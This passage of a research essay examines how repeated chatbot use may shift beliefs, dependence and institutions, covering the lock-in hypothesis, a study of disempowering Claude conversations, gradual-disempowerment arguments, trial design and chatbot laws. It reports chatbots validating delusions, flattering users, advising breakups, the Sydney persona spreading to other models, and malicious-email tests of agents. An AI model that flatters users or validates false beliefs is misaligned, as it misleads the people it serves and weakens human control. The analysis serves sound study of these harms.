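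Measuring attitudes more than once during the trial would help distinguish these cases. By the third week, the second feed would have produced most of its eventual effect, while the first would have produced only 0.03 SD. Gauthier and colleagues asked about policy priorities, the Trump investigations and Ukraine only once, at the end of the seven weeks, so their results can't show whether the shift was still growing.

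### Why one person's feed is not enough

All these experiments changed some people's feeds while nearly everyone around them kept their usual ones. Suppose an algorithm makes each user 2 degrees colder towards the other party through their own feed, and another 3 degrees colder through friends, relatives and politicians whom it has also influenced. If researchers switch off the algorithm for one person, only the 2 degrees can disappear. The other 3 degrees affect the comparison group too, so they cancel out when researchers compare the two groups. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because both groups still live among the same users.

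Felton describes several ways such effects could spread. Users show posts to people who don't use the platform, and one person's low mood can affect their friends. Someone who quits may be left out of plans that their friends make online. Larger institutions also adapt to a public that uses social media. A teenager who quits for a month avoids none of this, and may feel more excluded than before.

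Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning whole groups, for example by changing the feeds of every pupil in some schools and none in others. Pupils would then have the same kind of feed as the friends they see every day. This design would still miss effects that spread through national politics or the news, because those reach every school.

The experiment on habit has the same limitation. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, but they studied people whose friends had received neither payments nor limits. If one person's scrolling leads friends to scroll more, self-control problems would account for a larger share of total use.

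## When many people are influenced at once

Some writers on AI risk think that slow changes in hundreds of millions of people could end in a catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of their governments and economies.

Slow individual change can lead to such an outcome only if three more things are true. The influence has to push many people in the same direction. Institutions that would normally correct the result, such as newspapers, courts, markets and elections, have to weaken. And the change has to be hard to reverse.

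### Small shifts in large populations

Suppose willingness to use political violence follows a bell curve in a population of one billion, and anyone more than 3 SD above the average is dangerous. About 1.35 million people would be above that threshold. If everyone becomes 0.1 SD more willing, the number rises to about 1.87 million, an increase of 38 per cent. With a threshold of 4 SD, far fewer people are dangerous, but the same shift increases their number by 52 per cent. For comparison, in the experiment on X, political attitudes shifted by 0.12 SD after seven weeks.

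The direction of the push matters as much as its size.

| Who moves by 0.1 SD | Change in the average | People above +3 SD | People below −3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 1.35 million | 1.35 million |
| Everyone, upwards | +0.1 SD | 1.87 million | 0.97 million |
| Everyone, up or down at random | None | 1.42 million | 1.42 million |
| Everyone, further the way they already lean | None | 1.87 million | 1.87 million |

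Random pushes almost entirely cancel out, and among a billion people they would typically move the average by about 0.000003 SD. The last row is the closest to a chatbot that agrees with everybody, which doesn't change the average but produces more extremists on both sides.

A shift in the average also matters in the middle of the curve. If a country is evenly split on a referendum, a 0.1 SD shift raises support from 50 to 54 per cent.

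### Shared models and similar ideas

Personalised feeds may push two neighbours in different directions. But developers have mostly trained chatbots on the combined preferences of all their users, as Qiu, He and colleagues point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). If such a chatbot leans slightly towards one answer, it does so for everyone who asks the question.

There is some evidence of homogenisation, in which people's ideas become more alike. Qiu and colleagues cite studies of writing and brainstorming in which groups using language models produced less varied work. But two people can accept the same suggested sentence and still disagree about politics, so similar text is weak evidence of similar views.

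Competition between companies might help if their models erred in different directions, but one case suggests that models can also pick up the same habits. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in early 2023, it sometimes adopted a persona called Sydney, and users posted the conversations online. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that those posts entered the training data of later models, and that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this. The correction worked, but it was an easy case because Sydney's behaviour was so obviously strange.

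### Models that learn from people who learned from models

According to the lock-in hypothesis, AI models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back to them, and then relearn them from the same people, until a population settles on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop.

Suppose 100 people are trying to estimate an unknown number, and each keeps taking noisy measurements. They report their beliefs to an AI system, which combines them and sends back the result. They treat the result as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier reports. They become more confident than they should be and report that confidence to the AI system, which passes it on again.

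The AI system gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. With N − 1 people, each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old beliefs by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Whether early errors fade depends on the number of people multiplied by two weights: how much each person trusts the AI's beliefs, and how much the AI trusts each person's. If this product is 0.9, the influence of old beliefs dies away and everyone eventually reaches the right estimate. If it is 1.1, that influence grows with each trip between the people and the AI, and after 50 trips it is 117 times its original size. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and can't outweigh it, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people, the product passes 1 as soon as both weights exceed 0.1, which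 doesn't require much trust.

That result depends heavily on how the AI system combines the reports. If it averaged them, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. Their proof also shows only that the final belief will not be exactly right, and the error could be tiny.

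In the model, if people mistake a friend's repetition of the AI system's answer for fresh confirmation, letting them talk to each other can only bring lock-in closer. Relying on a variety of sources helps when those sources have evidence of their own.

The researchers used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit, and an authority that summarised those opinions and broadcast the summary. On all four topics, opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can run in ordinary language. It is weak evidence of how people would behave, because the same small model played every part, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and nobody received new evidence.

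The usage data come from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site offering free access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, mainly in messages about morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop is real, variety should start to fall faster when a new model version, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test.

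The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but the loss was clear in only two, and not in the main one (p = 0.07). A new version might also change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The loop is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has locked a real population into a false belief.

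### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for individual harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. It rated the potential for distorting reality as severe when Claude confirmed a delusion, and the potential for distorting actions as severe when someone handed over many personal decisions to Claude.

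Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with so few levels.

| What the study looked for | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorting beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
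| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Anthropic says in its own summary that the influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

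Claude distorted reality mostly by validating what users already believed and seldom by inventing things. That resembles the last row of the table of shifts, where people move further in the direction they already lean. Claude's advice about other people may vary less from user to user. In one group of conversations, it confidently labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. If Claude tends to give that advice whatever the circumstances, it could push many couples toward separating, but the study doesn't test this.

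Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within those subjects. But the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

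Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Ratings, like a user's threat to leave, can discourage only harm that people notice. A standard model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies to 360 test prompts.

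The study can't show how any of this accumulates, because it treats each conversation separately. If severe distortion of reality occurred at random, someone with one conversation a day would have about a 24 per cent chance of experiencing it at least once in a year. The overall rate would be the same if one user in 1,300 experienced it every day and everyone else never did. Only records that follow users over time could distinguish these two very different problems. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated disempowerment compounds, but this isn't one of their findings. The study also didn't compare these users with people who took their problems to a friend or a search engine.

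### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on institutions. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do.

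If AI systems come to do most of this work, people are no longer needed, and much of the incentive to treat them well disappears. This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The closest existing parallel is a state funded by oil revenue, which depends less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

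*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that each attempt to use one institution to repair another is reasonable alone, but that a reduced need for people weakens all the institutions at once. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

Weaker correction can do as much harm as stronger influence. The arithmetic is the same as for retention in one person. If a population drifts by 0.1 SD a year in a harmful direction and institutions undo half of the accumulated drift each year, the total drift levels off at 0.2 SD. If they undo only a tenth, it levels off at 1 SD. A weakened society may also fail suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that wear down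 resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent because people would have little left to bargain with. A strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' labor, and automated surveillance and security forces could stop a revolt early.

The main mechanism here is AI replacing human work, which doesn't require a chatbot to change anyone's mind. Evidence about whether repeated conversations influence people, or whether that influence fades, therefore has little bearing on the argument. Repeated use matters mostly because it may affect whether people would resist. Those who get their news, advice and company from AI systems may be less inclined to object, and those who have lost the skill to check the systems' work may be less able to.

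### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own the companies and machines. Income would go to the owners, and governments could tax any that went to AI systems. People with money would also still decide which culture sells. The likely result would be extreme concentration of power in a few people, with most others losing out. For everyone to lose power, the critique argues, AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, pursuing something other than what people want. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

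The point about ownership is strong, and Kulveit and colleagues don't fully explain why the few people running the leading states and companies would let themselves lose control. But it is less reassuring to everyone else, because a person with no shares and no political influence would be disempowered whether or not those few kept control.

The critique also argues that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond. That is true if people can see the problem and still have the means to act. The critique describes how this could fail in its most sympathetic version of the argument it criticizes, where people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks, and companies supply them. The ratings of Claude conversations make that preference plausible, though they come from a small, self-selected group of exchanges.

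### Backlash and adaptation

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, argued over them and organised against them. He borrows the image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that competition might defeat their efforts. Jedlička relies on historical analogy, which can show that backlash is likely but not that it will be strong enough or well aimed. He doesn't expect the backlash to be gentle, and suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social rupture before the technology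 arrives.

People have also adapted to earlier media. Kulveit and colleagues say that society slowly and painfully developed "cultural antibodies" to spam, online radicalisation and addiction to video games and social media. They worry that AI will produce new versions of these problems faster than people can learn to recognise them. Nobody has measured how fast either happens. People adapted quickly in the driving experiments, where feedback was immediate, but mistaken beliefs rarely bring feedback that soon.

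Users may also protect themselves by choosing how to use AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 51 daily chatbot users, concludes that how people use AI depends on whether they feel it gives them more agency. This is a reason not to see users as passive, but people can feel more capable without becoming so. For example, the people who thanked Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory presumably felt they had gained something.

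Much of the change in individuals looks reversible so far. When a conversation shifts someone's opinion, most of the shift fades within months, and people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks became a little less lonely. If slow influence does become permanent, the causes are more likely to be outside the individual. A government might no longer need its citizens' consent, or a generation might never learn to do without AI.

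## Testing and designing AI systems for long-term use

A month after releasing a chatbot, a company can't know how a year of use will affect people. It can run a randomised trial and wait for the results, study records of real use (field data), or use a language model to simulate users. The table builds on Mitchell and colleagues' comparison of these methods.

| Method | What it can establish | Usual duration | Main cost | Characteristic error |
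|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether a chatbot, or one way it behaves, causes a change | Weeks | Paying participants and keeping them in the study | People drop out, or behave differently because researchers are watching |
| Field data | What people do in ordinary life, including rare problems | Months or years | Getting access, since companies hold most of the records | Taking the causes of heavy use for its effects |
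| Simulated users | How a chatbot responds in situations too dangerous to try on people | A few simulated sessions | Computing time | The simulated person becomes less realistic as time goes on |

Simulation is fast and puts nobody at risk, but researchers can learn little from it about months of use. A simulated person doesn't change jobs, fall ill or make a new friend unless the researcher writes that in. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulated users can't reveal a kind of harm absent from the model's training data.

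Short trials have a different problem. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that excitement about a new tool, or belief in it, can distort people's first impressions. A two-week trial may therefore measure little more than reactions to novelty.

### How dropouts distort a trial

Attrition is the loss of participants during a study. If people leave at random, the estimate only becomes less precise, but if they leave for reasons connected with the outcome, it also becomes biased.

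Suppose researchers give a chatbot to 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. The chatbot makes 100 of its users 1 SD lonelier and has no effect on the rest, so its average effect is 0.10 SD. By the final survey, 60 of those 100 have left the study, along with 90 of the other 900. Only 40 of the remaining 850 are lonelier, so the average effect among them is 0.047 SD. Losing 15 per cent of the chatbot group has reduced the measured effect by more than half.

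Attrition can also exaggerate harm. If the loneliest people in the comparison group drop out because the study offers them nothing, those who remain will be less lonely than the original group, and the chatbot will look worse than it is. Equal dropout rates don't rule this out, because different kinds of people may be leaving each group.

Researchers can check how much the missing users matter by trying extreme assumptions about them. In the example, the effect would be 0.19 SD if the chatbot had made all 150 missing users lonelier, and 0.04 SD if it had affected none of them. It is better to keep surveying people after they stop using the chatbot, because they can still answer questions about loneliness, and their answers may be the most informative in the study.

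### One adequate test from start to finish

A good test of a general-purpose chatbot might last six months and begin with 3,450 adults who already use one. The researchers would randomly assign a third of them to the ordinary version, a third to a less sycophantic version and a third to no AI assistant at all. Comparing the two versions would show the effect of the chatbot's behaviour, and comparing their users with the group that had no assistant would show the effect of having a chatbot.

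The sample size a trial needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes nearly 1,600 people per group. If loneliness scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts this to about 800. Allowing for 30 per cent attrition raises the number needed to about 1,150.

Participants would answer surveys at the start and after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 26 weeks, so the researchers could distinguish an effect that levels off in the first month from one that is still growing. A random fifth of each group would answer only the first and last surveys, to show whether answering the questions changes people. The researchers would also have to keep the model fixed or record every update, since a new version halfway through could cause a change that looks like a gradual effect.

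Studies shouldn't rely on questionnaires alone. Participants could also write or solve problems without AI, share records of their calls and messages, and choose between an extra chatbot session and something else of similar value.

Some people in the no-AI group will use AI anyway. The researchers should still compare the groups as they assigned them, because people who comply probably differ from people who don't. This comparison understates the effect, so if a third of the no-AI group kept using AI as before, a true effect of 0.15 SD would look like 0.10 SD.

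At the end of the six months, a random half of each chatbot group would stop using the chatbot for two months while the other half continued. The difference between the halves would show how much of the effect fades. Letting participants choose whether to stop would be less useful, because the people who felt worst might quit first.

No participant would get a version more agreeable than the one already on sale, and an independent board would watch for harm. A participant who reported suicidal thoughts would get help from a clinician and stop using the assigned chatbot, but could keep answering the surveys. The board would compare the groups after each of the five later surveys and end the trial if one version were clearly hurting people. Five comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold carry about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the board would need a threshold of about 1.6 per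 cent each time to keep the overall chance at 5 per cent.

Paying every participant the same $40 a week, so that money doesn't affect the comparison, would cost about $3.6 million before salaries. Few university teams could afford that, but a large developer could. Researchers would still need field data to find very rare harms.

### What developers measure

OpenAI has tested for emotional reliance since October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a set of difficult conversations and scored whether the model's replies broke company rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7 per cent for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6 per cent for the October version.

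OpenAI has since added long conversations with simulated users who react to what the model writes. When it updated ChatGPT in August 2026, 96.1 per cent of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the reliance test were acceptable, compared with 98.9 per cent for the model it replaced, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI considered the two comparable. It reported a significant fall in the self-harm test, from 96.7 to 90.1 per cent, but saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users.

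A small difference in the failure rate per reply can become a large one over a conversation. If failures were independent, a model that scored 98.9 per cent would fail at least once in about 20 per cent of 20-reply conversations, and a model that scored 96.1 per cent would do so in about 55 per cent. The test conversations are deliberately hard, so neither figure describes ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest flagship model, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on reliance, self-harm and mental health.

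OpenAI also estimates how common problems are among real users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence, or 1.2 million of 800 million people. The estimate doesn't show whether these are the same people every week. If they were different people each week, they would total about 62 million in a year.

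Another method replays real conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite only the last reply. This predicted that rule-breaking replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. When OpenAI checked the method by replaying GPT-5.5 against its own record, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. That is good accuracy for counting bad replies, but a replay can't show how the person would have answered the new reply or whether they would have come back the next day.

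Some tests now span several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. The notes cover acute danger but not reliance on ChatGPT. In tests across several conversations, the notes and related training increased safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a mistake in one conversation could still affect the next.

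OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents, show that it can test long exposure when the system is at risk. Each of 100 simulated runs contained 500 emails, a third of them malicious, and OpenAI saw no successful attack. The tests looked for the effect of repeated exposure on the agent and did not include the person who hands over their inbox.

Anthropic has published similar tests, including one in which a newer model takes over partway through a real conversation with an older one. But its study of 1.5 million Claude conversations rated each one separately. Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a severe scale, so a companion that slowly made its users dependent might never approach it.

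None of these evaluations follows the same users over months to see how they are doing. OpenAI could do this, because its report on ChatGPT adoption tracked accounts for six months, but that report counted messages and kinds of task. OpenAI's trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer, since it measured loneliness and dependence in the same people over four weeks. A company could randomly assign a small share of consenting users to a less agreeable version for six months and survey both groups. This would cost far less than recruiting participants from scratch, and the participants would already have chosen to use the product.

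### Design measures and the evidence for them

Reducing sycophancy is the design change with the best evidence. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues tested it directly and found small benefits for how people felt about their social lives.

The evidence is weaker for limiting relationship-seeking behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a life of its own. Based on the trial by Kirk and colleagues, such limits would probably reduce attachment, but they have no proven health benefit. The coldest version in that trial also had drawbacks, so making a chatbot as cold as possible isn't a good solution either.

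Break reminders are common, but little evidence supports them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* mentions gentle reminders during long sessions. The nearest experimental evidence is from Allcott and colleagues, whose participants used social media less when they could set their own limits. But a reminder that people can dismiss with a tap is much weaker than a limit they chose in advance. Reminders also respond only to the length of one session, so someone who chats for 2 hours and 50 minutes every day would spend almost 20 hours a week with a chatbot without ever seeing a reminder set for three hours.

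Letting users switch off memory is good for privacy, but it may do little about attachment, which memory hardly affected in the trials described earlier. Switching it off might make a chatbot less likely to agree with the user. In the experiment in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, 266 people read a statement against their view on a controversial topic, debated the topic with a standard chatbot, or debated it with a chatbot that had information about their background and opinions. People's opinions hardly changed, while the chatbots' positions moved considerably towards theirs. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had the personal information. That information came from a questionnaire and the debate took one session, so the result only hints at the effect of months of stored memory.

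The experiment in which people gave up ChatGPT suggests that AI use displaces human contact. If it does, referring people to friends, family or professionals makes sense. But developers score whether the reply contains a suitable suggestion, which doesn't measure whether the person then contacts anyone. A trial could find out by asking people a week later or checking whom they called.

The best-supported measure is also the one users are least likely to ask for. In the studies described earlier, people tended to prefer sycophantic chatbots, gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations and, at least at first, found warm chatbots more engaging. The Decoder describes this dilemma for OpenAI, which wants ChatGPT to support users' stability, while many users are drawn to the human-like style that can put them at risk. A company that adopts the measure alone may lose customers to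 competitors, which is an argument for rules that apply to all companies.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have started to write such rules, mostly for children. California's companion-chatbot statute, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many interactions. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must, at least every three hours, remind the user that it isn't human and suggest a break. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique for forming habits, but legislators removed that provision.

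California went further in September 2026 with laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Developers will also have to assess the risks a model poses to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. An auditor could examine what happens to children who use a product for months, which a quicker and cheaper check of replies to test prompts would miss.

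New York's rules for AI companions took effect in November 2025 and protect adults as well as children. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* explains that the law defines a companion partly by its ability to retain information from earlier sessions. Operators must tell users they aren't talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

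A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18, including flattery, claims of a personal relationship, and encouragement to keep secrets or withdraw from other people. Companies must treat users as minors unless they have confirmed that those users are adults, and face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

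The new law also bars a chatbot from using what a minor revealed about their health or personal life in an earlier session. This would stop a companion chatbot from using what a child confided last month to seem closer. Read literally, it might also stop a chatbot from remembering that a 15-year-old mentioned suicide yesterday. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to retain that kind of information. How regulators treat such summaries could matter more for children's safety than the ban on flattery.

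Critics have focused on the law's wording, which doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the industry group Tech:NYC objected to the law's "vague language". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Boston 25 News that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. But researchers have shown that people can build and compare more and less sycophantic chatbots, so regulators could base a definition on tests.

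China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft was stricter about time than the American laws, requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft also required providers to assess users' dependence and barred them from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The adopted rules may differ in detail.

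The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban sets no time limits, but the Act's preamble mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time". That wording fits repeated interaction better than any three-hour rule. Proving a case would be difficult, because a regulator would have to show that the technique, rather than the user's circumstances, caused harm that built up over many sessions.

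| Law | Rule about one long session | Rule about repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Break reminder for minors every three hours | Covers systems that can sustain a relationship |
| California, signed September 2026 | Limits on sessions | Risk assessment and audit could cover it |
| New York, in force since November 2025 | "Not human" reminder every three hours | Covers systems that retain earlier sessions |
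| New York, from January 2027 | Bans specific kinds of output to minors | No use of minors' health or personal details from earlier sessions |
| China, December 2025 draft | Reminder after two hours | Providers assess dependence |
| European Union, in force since February 2025 | None | Preamble counts harm that accumulates |

Most of these rules concern what a chatbot says or how long one session lasts, because inspectors can check both from a transcript. China's draft came closest to regulating the effect on the person, by asking providers to judge who has become dependent. Providers would have to monitor users' emotional lives closely to do that, and could use what they learned to keep dependent users from leaving. A rule that made providers commission independent studies of consenting users would give regulators similar evidence without requiring companies to assess everyone.
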